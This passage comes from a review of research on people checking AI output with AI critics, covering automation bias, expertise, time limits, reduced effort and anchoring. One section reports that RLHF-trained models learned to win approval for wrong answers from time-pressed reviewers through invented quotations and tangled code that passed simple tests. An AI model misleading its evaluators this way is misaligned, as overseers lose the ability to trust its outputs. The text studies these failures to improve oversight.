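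Participants were poor at telling when they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the silent defects they missed, and their average confidence was only slightly higher on the ones they resolved. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the resolved tasks and 5.8 on the missed ones. This doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped them find more defects, because anyone who found a defect then needed time to fix it.

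### How practice changes a reviewer

The programmers resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between rounds they saw the results of their first three tasks, and some learned that code they had been sure of was wrong. They went beyond the required checks in roughly 92% of tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 30.6% of tasks in the first round and 54.3% in the second.

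Participants may have learned what to test, or they may just have become suspicious. One said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Either way, the 24-point rise between rounds was larger than the 18-point gap between intermediate and advanced programmers. Researchers who give feedback during a study therefore partly shape the performance they measure. Practice can also remove the benefit of a critic. Google DeepMind found that assistance stopped helping practised reviewers.

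Programmers' heightened alertness after a visible failure may not last. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. The overall success rates in the paper imply 14 successes after a visible failure, but these two figures add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the group of 11, the difference is no longer statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.14).

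### When experts defer anyway

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that experience did not protect radiologists from wrong suggestions. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which describes how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

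| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Both columns come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so the difference between them combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. It doesn't show how these radiologists would have done alone. The AI system was simulated, so the result isn't due to the weakness of AI in 2023, but radiologists may expect different things of an AI system now.

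*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested experts on an error that took almost no skill to spot. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for teachers shown four correct answers and 2 for those shown only one. The researchers randomly attributed the mark of 5 to a human colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

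When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of 22%. The raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval of −0.63 to 0.41 doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

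The AI label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' error. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, and on average the teachers removed only about half of that error even when correcting a colleague's harsh mark. Because every teacher saw a 5 first, the study can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing it.

The list revealed the answer, so the teachers who let a harsh mark stand almost certainly knew enough to correct it. They may have respected the AI's strictness, felt it wasn't their place to overrule it, or skimmed the list. Their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Expertise helps reviewers recognise errors but doesn't make them look for errors or act on them.

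The effect of the label did not vary significantly with teaching experience. For harsh marks, it was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. An article from Monash Business School, *AI blind spot*, quotes one of the researchers calling these teachers "the most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade". That claim is too strong, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing reliably. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because some of the intervals overlap.

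Experts can also err by ignoring good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

### Measuring expertise instead of assuming it

A reviewer's job title may be a poor guide to their skill at the study's task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through the platform Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Unaided, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone had just completed a short training module on effective praise, which may have removed the tutors' advantage.

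With AI suggestions, the Prolific group did better than the tutors, averaging 74% to 77% accuracy across the assisted conditions against 70% to 73%. But the researchers had set the AI to be right 80% of the time, so anyone who accepted every suggestion would have beaten both groups. The Prolific group gained by deferring more, but did worse when the AI was wrong. On those items, seeing only the AI's verdict raised the Prolific group's error rate from 53.6% unaided to 75.5%, and the tutors' from 51.6% to 66.0%. Which group looks better therefore depends partly on how often the researchers make the AI wrong.

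Researchers should also measure knowledge of the subject separately from experience with AI tools. Dissanayake and colleagues found that proficiency in Python was associated with resolving defects but experience with AI agents was not. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, the researchers recorded how much and how recently each radiologist had classified mammograms, and asked separately about AI tools. Recency matters because someone with twenty years in a profession may not have done the task for the last ten.

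Researchers can't reliably infer expertise from the way people write. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), novices who took a test with an AI assistant wrote longer questions with more jargon than experts did, often because they had copied the test's wording. But experts were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements.

The most direct measure of reviewing skill is a pretest, in which each person reviews items of the same kind without help. It should include sound items as well as flawed ones, so that reviewers can't score well just by flagging many items. Researchers can then test whether assistance helps weaker or stronger reviewers more, but they need an unaided score separate from the pretest to calculate the benefit.

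Suppose that 100 equally skilled reviewers each catch half of all flaws on average, and that the AI critic does not help them. On a pretest with ten flawed items, their scores will differ by luck alone. The lower-scoring half will catch about 3.8 flaws on average and the upper half about 6.2. On ten new flawed items with the critic, both halves will average about 5. Because of this regression to the mean, the "weak" reviewers will appear to have gained 1.2 flaws and the "strong" ones to have lost 1.2, though nobody's ability has changed.

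Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed that using the same X-rays to measure both unaided error and the benefit of assistance can distort the relationship between them. When they did this for 140 radiologists, the less accurate radiologists seemed to benefit clearly more (p < .001). When they used separate X-rays, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict the benefit either.

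This result casts doubt on the common assumption that the least experienced reviewers gain most. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which they did, but many of the studies had an experience group with only one reader.

With a pretest and separate items for the main study, researchers can fit a model such as

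expected score = a + b × assisted + c × skill + d × assisted × skill,

where "assisted" is 1 for a reviewer with the critic and 0 for one without, and "skill" is the pretest score. The benefit for a reviewer of a given skill is then b + d × skill. If d is negative, weaker reviewers gain more. A short pretest measures skill imprecisely, which pulls the estimate of d towards zero, so a null result may only mean that the pretest was too short. The choice of score also matters. A reviewer who catches 90% of flaws unaided can gain at most ten percentage points, so d may be negative simply because strong reviewers have little room to improve.

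### Instructions, pay and screening

Capable reviewers may still do a different job from the one the researchers intended. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI grader. Each had 20 minutes to check the AI's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers explained that university rules required a person to check the grades and identify possible errors.

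Most participants began by regrading the answers and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish this way, and many were frustrated. One said the layout of the answers had led them back to "old habits of grading exams". Participants then considered checking only a subset, such as answers with full marks or none, or the work of students the AI had narrowly failed.

They also differed in what they looked for. One searched for points that the AI had wrongly awarded, and felt bad about taking them away. Another in the same group looked for correct work that the AI had missed, because too many points "do not hurt the student". These two would catch different errors in the same set. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors anyone found, so the study can't show which approach works best. But the differences between reviewers do show that "check the AI's work"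 is too vague an instruction. Reviewers need to know which kinds of error count, whether to examine every item, and whether a missed flaw is worse than a false alarm.

Two of the four groups afterwards designed interfaces with no button for accepting or rejecting individual grades, only one for finishing the task. A participant in another group proposed starting with the grades in which the AI had least confidence. Such changes may make the work more bearable, but in an experiment they also determine which flaws reviewers see, so both conditions need the same changes wherever possible.

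Reviewers also infer from their pay what matters. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals and found that experts more often reviewed AI output critically, while novices more often copied it and checked only the surface. But people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding were less likely to finish the task. A flat fee per item would therefore reward superficial checking. A bonus for each flaw found would reward false alarms unless reviewers also lost money for them. Without any stake in the result, even capable people may not try very hard. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had been more serious.

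Screening out careless reviewers makes the data cleaner, but the result then applies only to reviewers who would pass the same screen. Researchers should set the screening rule in advance, apply it before assigning people to conditions and report how many people it removed. If they drop reviewers afterwards for agreeing with the critic too readily, they remove behaviour that the study needs to measure.

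### Matching reviewers to the claim

A company that wants to know whether a critic will help its staff should test it on the reviewers who will use it, with their usual training, pay and workload. The CriticGPT study came close to this, because its contractors also produced training data for ChatGPT. Reviewers become practised over time, so a test in their first week may not predict their performance after six months.

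A study meant to support claims about overseeing more capable AI in future needs reviewers who can't reliably judge the work alone. If the concern is that people won't understand the work, the reviewers should lack the relevant knowledge. Imposing a handicap instead, such as too little time to read, tests something easier. A pretest can confirm that the reviewers are weaker than the AI on the items used in the study.

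To estimate a ceiling on performance, researchers need the best experts they can find, with ample time and a good reason to use it. If these experts accept many of a critic's false claims, less able reviewers working under worse conditions will probably accept at least as many. However, novices may gain a great deal from a critic that doesn't help experts, because the experts may already have known everything in its critiques.

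## Time limits and reduced effort

A reviewer usually finds more flaws in an hour than in five minutes. Researchers measuring how much a critic helps must therefore decide how long each group may work, and a poor choice can make a useless critic look valuable.

### Three time rules

| Time rule | What the comparison estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The critic's benefit to people who face that deadline | A tight limit handicaps unassisted search and exaggerates the benefit |
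| No limit | The critic's benefit, plus the effect of any change in how long people work | The assisted group may do better only because it works longer, or worse because it stops sooner |
| Matched time | The benefit of spending some of the same minutes on critiques instead of unaided search | Reviewers with time to fill may search more than they would at work, and any time saving disappears |

A tight time limit can greatly increase the measured benefit of AI assistance. In an invented example, unassisted reviewers catch 40% of flaws in 12 minutes, and the share they still miss shrinks at a constant rate as they keep looking. They would catch 12% in three minutes and 92% in an hour. Assisted reviewers have an AI critic that reports half of the flaws. They spend two minutes reading its critiques, accept the true ones and search unaided for the rest of the time. They would catch 52% in three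 minutes and 96% in an hour. The critic therefore raises the share of flaws caught by 40 percentage points under the short limit and by about four under the long one.

Measurements of an AI critic's benefit under different time limits can all be valid, but it is a mistake to quote the benefit without the limit. If reviewers at work get three minutes per item, a three-minute limit measures the benefit that matters to their employer. Bowman and colleagues set a five-minute limit on the QuALITY questions to make people weaker than the AI. A very short limit can also reduce the critic's measured benefit, because reviewers run out of time before they have checked its claims.

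Without a time limit, people work for as long as they choose, as they do in many jobs. But assisted reviewers may take longer than unassisted ones because they also have critiques to check. In OpenAI's experiment with summaries, reviewers who saw eight critiques took no longer than those who saw none, but other studies may not get the same result.

Researchers can match time by keeping everyone for the same length of session, as in the pilot where some students continue unaided while others receive AI feedback. They can also pair each unassisted reviewer with an assisted one and give both the time the assisted reviewer used. If both groups use all of a fixed time limit, their times already match. However, if an assisted reviewer who would normally stop after reading the critiques uses the remaining time to search the work, the study will miss a reduction in effort that would occur in practice.

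### How much of a gain is extra time

Suppose a study has no time limit. Unassisted reviewers catch 40% of flaws in an average of 12 minutes, and assisted reviewers catch 55% in 18 minutes. The critic appears to add 15 percentage points.

If the chance of a miss shrinks at a constant rate with time, unassisted reviewers who miss 60% of flaws in 12 minutes would miss 0.6^1.5 of them in 18, because 18 minutes is 1.5 times as long. So

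share caught in 18 minutes = 1 − 0.6^1.5 ≈ 53.5%.

Extra time alone could account for 13.5 of the 15 points, which leaves 1.5 for the critic.

This calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that reviewers never tire or run out of places to look. Real reviewers might differ in at least two ways. They might be unable to find half of the flaws however long they look, so extra time would soon stop helping. Or they might need six minutes to read the work before they can find anything. The table shows what unassisted reviewers would catch in each case.

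| Minutes allowed | Constant rate | Half the flaws are out of reach | Six minutes of reading first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.5% | 27.6% | 0% |
| 12 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 18 | 53.5% | 45.5% | 64% |
| 24 | 64% | 48% | 78.4% |

All three columns fit the 40% the study observed, but they imply different effects for the critic. If half the flaws are out of reach, the critic adds 9.5 points. If reviewers have to read first, assisted reviewers do nine points worse than unassisted reviewers would have done in the same time.

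To test the assumption that the rate is constant, researchers can randomly assign unassisted reviewers to limits of 6, 12, 18 and 24 minutes. If the assumption holds, the logarithm of the share of errors missed starts at zero at zero minutes and falls in a straight line as the time limit increases. With a smaller budget, researchers can add just one group of unassisted reviewers who get 18 minutes, which gives the main comparison without any assumption about the curve.

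Researchers shouldn't estimate the curve from people who chose their own times. Those who stay longer may be more diligent, or they may be struggling, and the programmers who resolved silent defects took longer partly because they had to fix them. Counting what reviewers have found by minute 12 of an 18-minute session isn't a good substitute for a 12-minute limit either, because people who know they have 18 minutes pace themselves. Researchers also need to count false alarms at every limit, since people who keep looking may start to report flaws that aren't there.

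### Wrong answers under short limits

Wen and colleagues found that reviewers with a ten-minute limit approved wrong programs 18 percentage points more often after RLHF. Reviewers with a three-minute limit also approved more wrong answers about long passages. Their approval rate rose from 41% to 65% when the training reward came from judgements of similar answers, and from 47% to 70% when it came from people's general preferences between chatbots. The study had no critic, so reviewers saw only the model's output, which for the passages included an argument for its answer.

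The time limit can't explain the rise by itself, because it was the same before and after training. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, approval of wrong outputs rose much less under the same limits.

Reviewers didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the passages for both models. On programs, they spent an average of 540 seconds before the model was trained and 558 after, and wrote slightly more tests after. But if most people work until the deadline, similar times don't show that they had enough time for both models. The trained model's outputs may have needed much longer to check.

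More time would probably have helped reviewers check the passages, which were far too long to read in three minutes. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including made-up quotations. A reviewer with half an hour could find out that a quotation wasn't in the passage. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed all four of a reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the full collection. With more time, the reviewer might have traced the logic or written harder tests.

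The scoring may also have interacted with the deadline. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" responses as rejections. If a more persuasive wrong answer moved a reviewer from unsure to 75% confident in it, this added a miss, even though the reviewer had not caught the error before. People who are short of time are presumably unsure more often.

The time limit probably increased misses for both the original and the trained models, and it may have widened the gap between them. The study had no untimed group, so the size of these effects is unknown. Researchers could measure them by giving people 10, 30 or 60 minutes with programs from both models. If the 18-point rise shrinks as the limit grows, the short limit caused part of it. The 2024 models were small, so a new experiment would need current ones.

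### Searching less because an AI has already searched

Effort reduction means that reviewers search less on their own because an AI has already searched. It differs from anchoring, in which the AI's words pull a reviewer's judgement or attention towards something specific, such as a false claim about the third paragraph. A reviewer who has reduced their effort looks at less of the work, but isn't necessarily drawn towards any particular conclusion or passage.

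Anchoring on an AI critic's claims and reduced effort can both make reviewers miss flaws that the critic overlooked, so catching fewer of these flaws doesn't show which one occurred. To separate them, researchers could tell some reviewers that an AI has already checked the work but withhold what it found, so they have no claims to anchor on. If these reviewers catch fewer flaws than reviewers who weren't told about an AI check, reduced effort is the more likely reason.

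Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to measure reduced effort separately from how people weigh AI advice. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could look things up and earned a bonus for each correct answer. In the second of two stages, each person judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, including one without AI help.

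| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| Time per statement | 48.3 seconds | 44.6 seconds |
| Reported using an outside source | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| Clicked the supplied search link | 41.8% | 37.2% |

The paper reports a 9% to 11% reduction in effort, though time fell by only about 8%. People with the AI did better in less time, so extra time can't explain their gain. If the researchers had matched the times, the gain might have been slightly larger.

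People reduced their effort most where the AI was confident. They spent 7.0 seconds less on statements that the AI rated above 75% and 4.4 seconds less on those it rated below 25%, but only 1.0 second less on the rest. They searched less whether the AI leaned towards true or false, which distinguishes reduced effort from a pull towards one answer. In the first stage, where everyone saw the AI's probability, people spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI was certain were true than on those it rated at 50%. This larger figure overstates the effect of the advice if, as the researchers suspect, people also find the statements rated as certainly true slightly easier.

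Participants also under-responded to the AI. When it rated a statement above 69% or below 33%, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Reduced effort and under-response can both lower accuracy, but they call for different remedies, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated them separately:

1. From the answers that people gave without AI, they estimated how informative a person's own research was at each level of effort.
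2. They applied those estimates to the amounts of effort that people made with the AI.
3. They compared people's final answers with the best possible combination of their own research and the AI's probability.

The drop in effort did little harm overall, lowering the chance that people's own research pointed to the right answer by 0.1 points (standard error 0.2). On statements that the AI rated below 25%, it lowered that chance by 2.7 points (standard error 1.3). Poor weighing of the evidence reduced accuracy more. Ideal weighing would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own research would alone have raised it by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Two of the researchers had earlier found the opposite among professional radiologists, who distrusted the AI but weren't overconfident.

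The method depends on the three effort measures capturing all the effort that matters. Someone who spends the same 45 seconds on a page but reads it less carefully looks no different in the data, so the damage may be greater than the estimate. The researchers didn't preregister this part of the analysis. Their AI gave a number, so the result may not apply to a critic that gives reasons a reviewer can check. People might search less after reading a detailed critique, or more because it gives them somewhere to start.

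A better AI could make reduced effort more common. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on 5,000 of the statements. It was right 86.4% of the time, versus 73.3% for GPT-4o, and was very unsure about far fewer statements. If people still search least when the AI is confident, with this model they would search less on many more statements.

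### When reporting a flaw takes work

Reviewers also save effort on reporting, which researchers can mistake for a failure to detect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. Each person checked ten figures. The researchers randomly varied three things:

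- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- People who marked a figure as wrong either did or did not have to type the correct one.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. When people had to type a correction, they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. In signal detection terms, they became more reluctant to report errors, with no sign that they became worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The published abstract of *Bias in the Loop* (2026) mentions the extra misses but not the drop in false alarms, which makes the typing requirement look more harmful than it was.

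Having to find the correct figure may have prevented false alarms, because someone who suspects an error but arrives at the same figure as the AI will realise that the AI was right. Others may have noticed an error but accepted the AI's figure to avoid typing a correction. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

In studies of critiques, the conditions often differ in how much work it takes to report a flaw. In OpenAI's experiment with summaries, for instance, copying a critique from the menu took only a click, so assisted reviewers may have decided that minor flaws they found themselves weren't worth writing up. Researchers can reduce this problem by having everyone first mark the location of each flaw with a click and explain it later.

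The accuracy of the first three figures made no meaningful difference to later performance. But Beck and colleagues describe no feedback during the task, so people who missed the early errors presumably didn't know those figures were wrong. The bonus had no clear effect either, though this was a weak test of pay because the bonus averaged 7.5 pence per person, on top of a fee of £1.95.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also raised more false alarms. Four of the seven figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics: rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every figure. With a more reliable AI, the sceptics might have had no advantage. Also, fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes.

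Some misses had little to do with effort. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the reporting rules to recognise. More searching wouldn't help someone who didn't understand those rules. The study had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions reduced effort.

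### Measuring effort

Time on task is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on figures they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. But when the researchers divided people into four groups by time and adjusted for other factors, those who took longer were more accurate and also raised more false alarms. If a few people left the page open during a break, their long times could hide such a pattern in a simple correlation.

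Total time is especially misleading when only one group has critiques to read. If an assisted reviewer spends ten minutes on an item, including three reading critiques, at most seven minutes went to searching for errors. Researchers can track this by putting the critiques in a separate panel and recording when it is open.

The number of sources a person opens measures checking more directly. In the first stage of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants clicked the search link for 36.0% of statements but said they had used an outside source for 63.7%. Participants may have searched in another window or exaggerated. A click also doesn't prove that the participant read the page.

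For code, researchers can count the tests reviewers write. In the study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers wrote slightly more tests, with slightly more variety, after the model was trained, but they made more mistakes, probably because the model had learned to pass the simple kind of test they wrote. Researchers should therefore record whether any of the tests could have exposed the flaw.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated and varied which sections had the label between participants. They measured how long the eyes rested on a section and how far they jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest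 skimming.

Participants looked at code for longer when it was labelled. The difference was about 5 seconds (33%) on one six-line section and 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line section, but negligible on very short ones. The jumps in their gaze were about the same length with and without the label. Many participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of these jumps gave no sign of it. Twenty said their approach hadn't changed, though even they tended to give labelled sections some extra attention. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, though they can help explain it.

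The label described the code as written by an AI and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some by comparing it with the code, so part of the extra time may come from this comparison rather than from suspicion of AI. Khojah and colleagues inserted faults into the files but didn't score whether anyone found them, so nobody knows whether the extra time helped. Their result doesn't contradict the evidence of reduced effort, because people may look harder at work that an AI has written but less hard at work that an AI has already checked.

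To test whether the effort was useful, which none of these measures shows, researchers can plant flaws that they know the critic doesn't report and count how many each group catches. If assisted reviewers open fewer sources and catch fewer of these flaws, the lost effort mattered. If they open fewer sources but catch just as many, the checks they gave up probably weren't helping.

### Reporting accuracy and cost together

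Saving effort may be the reason for using a critic, so reduced effort isn't always a failure. Agarwal and colleagues also let the AI decide the statements it was confident about, while people judged the rest with its help. Average human time fell from 45 to 20 seconds per statement, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 74.9%. Nobody checked the statements on which the AI was confident but wrong. The arrangement was still worthwhile because people had been overruling the AI too often and every mistake counted equally. It might not be worthwhile if a few of the unchecked mistakes could be disastrous.

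Measuring only accuracy can also make a critic look good when it takes too much of reviewers' time. In the invented example, unassisted reviewers catch 40% of flaws at 12 minutes per item, and assisted reviewers catch 55% at 18 minutes per item. If one item in ten contains a flaw, 100 items contain ten flaws, of which unassisted reviewers catch four and assisted reviewers 5.5. The assisted group works 600 minutes longer to catch 1.5 more flaws, or 400 minutes for each. That much time is justified to catch a fatal drug interaction but not a spelling mistake.

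A critic can also help people catch more flaws per hour even if it looks useless in a study that reports only hit rates. Suppose another critic lets people catch 38% of flaws when they spend six minutes on each item. If every item contains a flaw and there are always more items waiting, a reviewer with this critic catches 3.8 flaws an hour, compared with 2.0 unaided.

Studies should therefore report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the minutes per item for each condition. They should give the minutes separately for flawed and sound items, because most work in practice may be sound. The minutes should include any time later spent dealing with false alarms.

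A time saving also depends on the critic staying as good as it was in the study. Reviewers who have learned to search less may not notice if the critic gets worse. Researchers can test this by switching to a weaker critic partway through the study, without telling the reviewers, and measuring whether they start to search more.

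## Anchoring and over-reliance

Reviewers over-rely on an AI critic when they follow its wrong advice and do worse than they would have unaided. This can happen even when they work hard. Anchoring is the more general tendency of reviewers to be swayed by the critic's comments, and it can help when the comments are right.

Suppose a program has two bugs. An AI critic finds one but rates it minor, although it could delete users' files. The critic misses the other bug and flags a correct line. A reviewer who trusts this critic too much may report the correct line as a bug, miss the second bug and treat the first as minor. A study that only counts the bugs people find would detect just one of these three mistakes, the missed bug.

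| Mistake | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false critique | Share of reviewers who report the non-existent flaw | Share of unassisted reviewers who report it on their own |
| Overlooking a flaw the critic left out | Hit rate on that flaw | Unassisted reviewers' hit rate on the same flaw |
| Adopting the critic's view of severity | Severity rating of a real flaw | Ratings of the same flaw by people who saw a different severity, or none |

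Each comparison has to involve the same flaw or claim. Researchers can't measure anchoring by comparing the flaws a critic mentioned with those it left out, because the flaws a critic overlooks may also be hard for people to find.

### Starting from an AI's code review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers, all but one of them currently working as professionals, review short Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition:

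- In the manual condition, developers had no AI review.
- In the AI-review condition, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus (then running GPT-4), with its comments already attached to the code.
- In the complete-review condition, they started from comments that covered every planted problem and nothing else. The researchers wrote these comments, had ChatGPT rephrase them and told the developers that an AI had generated them.

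Developers could edit, delete or add comments. Any comment they left alone became part of their review, as with the pre-filled drafts in the CriticGPT study. The results cover 72 reviews, 24 per condition, and each condition used the same programs.

| | Manual | AI review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from it (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
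| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines covered by all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments. The averages in the table imply that they kept 81%, but the paper's headline figure is 89%, presumably because it averages the percentages for individual reviews, which gives a short AI review as much weight as a long one. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers considered most of the comments valid. However, comments stayed in unless somebody deleted them, and nobody established which of them were false, so the experiment can't show how often people accepted false critiques.

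There is better evidence about the problems that ChatGPT missed. Its reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. If the developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, their rate without help, they would have found 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 71%. They found 50%, which, if they did keep all of ChatGPT's, means they found only about one in seven of the problems it had missed. These figures are rough because they mix an average with a median.

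The AI review probably drew developers' attention away from the rest of the code. The problems that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder to find, but difficulty alone could explain the result only if developers working manually also found just one in seven of them. To reach 50% overall, those developers would then have had to find every problem that ChatGPT found, which is unlikely. Researchers could check this directly by counting how often the manual reviews covered the problems that ChatGPT missed.

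The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the researchers' regression, the odds of finding a planted problem were almost identical with and without the AI review, but the 95% interval runs from half the odds to double. If manual reviewers find 50% of the problems, reviewers with the AI review could find anywhere from 33% to 66%. At the upper end, there would be little sign of anchoring.

Developers who started from an AI review also tended to comment on the same places as one another. A typical review covered a similar number of lines in each condition, but the 24 manual reviews together covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's comments. This overlap could matter a great deal to a team that assigns two people to each program. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of the flaws will together catch 75%, but the second will add much less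 if both look mainly at the places flagged in the same AI review. A study that reports only the average hit rate per person would not show this effect.

Steering attention can sometimes help. Tufano and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people notice particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have missed.

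### Were the extra issues worth reporting?

Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments contained about four more issues than manual ones, but no more of the planted problems. Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate the issues' severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other issues that people found manually 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised 1.6. The researchers conclude that the AI review added mostly minor issues.

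The ratings support this only weakly. The two developers seldom disagreed by the full two points, but their agreement was modest (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They also rated the planted problems as worded in the complete review, and one of those comments began with the phrase "a critical bug". That wording may lead a rater to give a higher score than a neutral description of the same bug would. Researchers who want a fair rating of severity should first remove such words from every comment.

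Nor does the experiment show whether the developers adopted ChatGPT's view of severity, since nobody asked them to rate the issues they reported.

### What the complete review isolates

When an AI review fails to help, the review may be poor or people may be using it badly. The complete review rules out the first explanation, because its comments are all correct and cover every planted problem. If it still doesn't help, the cause must be how people use it or the task itself.

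The developers kept essentially all of the comments, so distrust didn't stop them from benefiting, but they saved no time. Their reviews averaged 57 minutes, compared with 42 for manual reviews, although the difference was not statistically significant and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 time measurements as faulty. Reading and writing comments took 17 minutes instead of 12. Even when every comment is right, a reviewer doesn't know that and has to understand each one and check it against the code.

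The complete review didn't noticeably stop developers from looking for other problems either. They added an average of 5.6 issues to the four they started with. In the manual condition, developers reported an average of 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted, so they found a similar number of other issues, between five and six. A short, accurate list may therefore distract people less than ChatGPT's longer one did, but with 24 reviews per condition this is tentative.

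The complete review contains no false claims and omits none of the planted problems, so it can't show whether people resist false claims or overlook problems that the critic omits. To isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote the review, the researchers would also have needed a condition in which developers got the same comments but thought a colleague had written them.

### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

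*Human-AI Complementarity*, by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and others at Google DeepMind, has much more data on what people do when the AI is wrong. Reviewers recruited through Prolific judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the AI model Gemini, and could search the web. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the ground truth.

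The assistant was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

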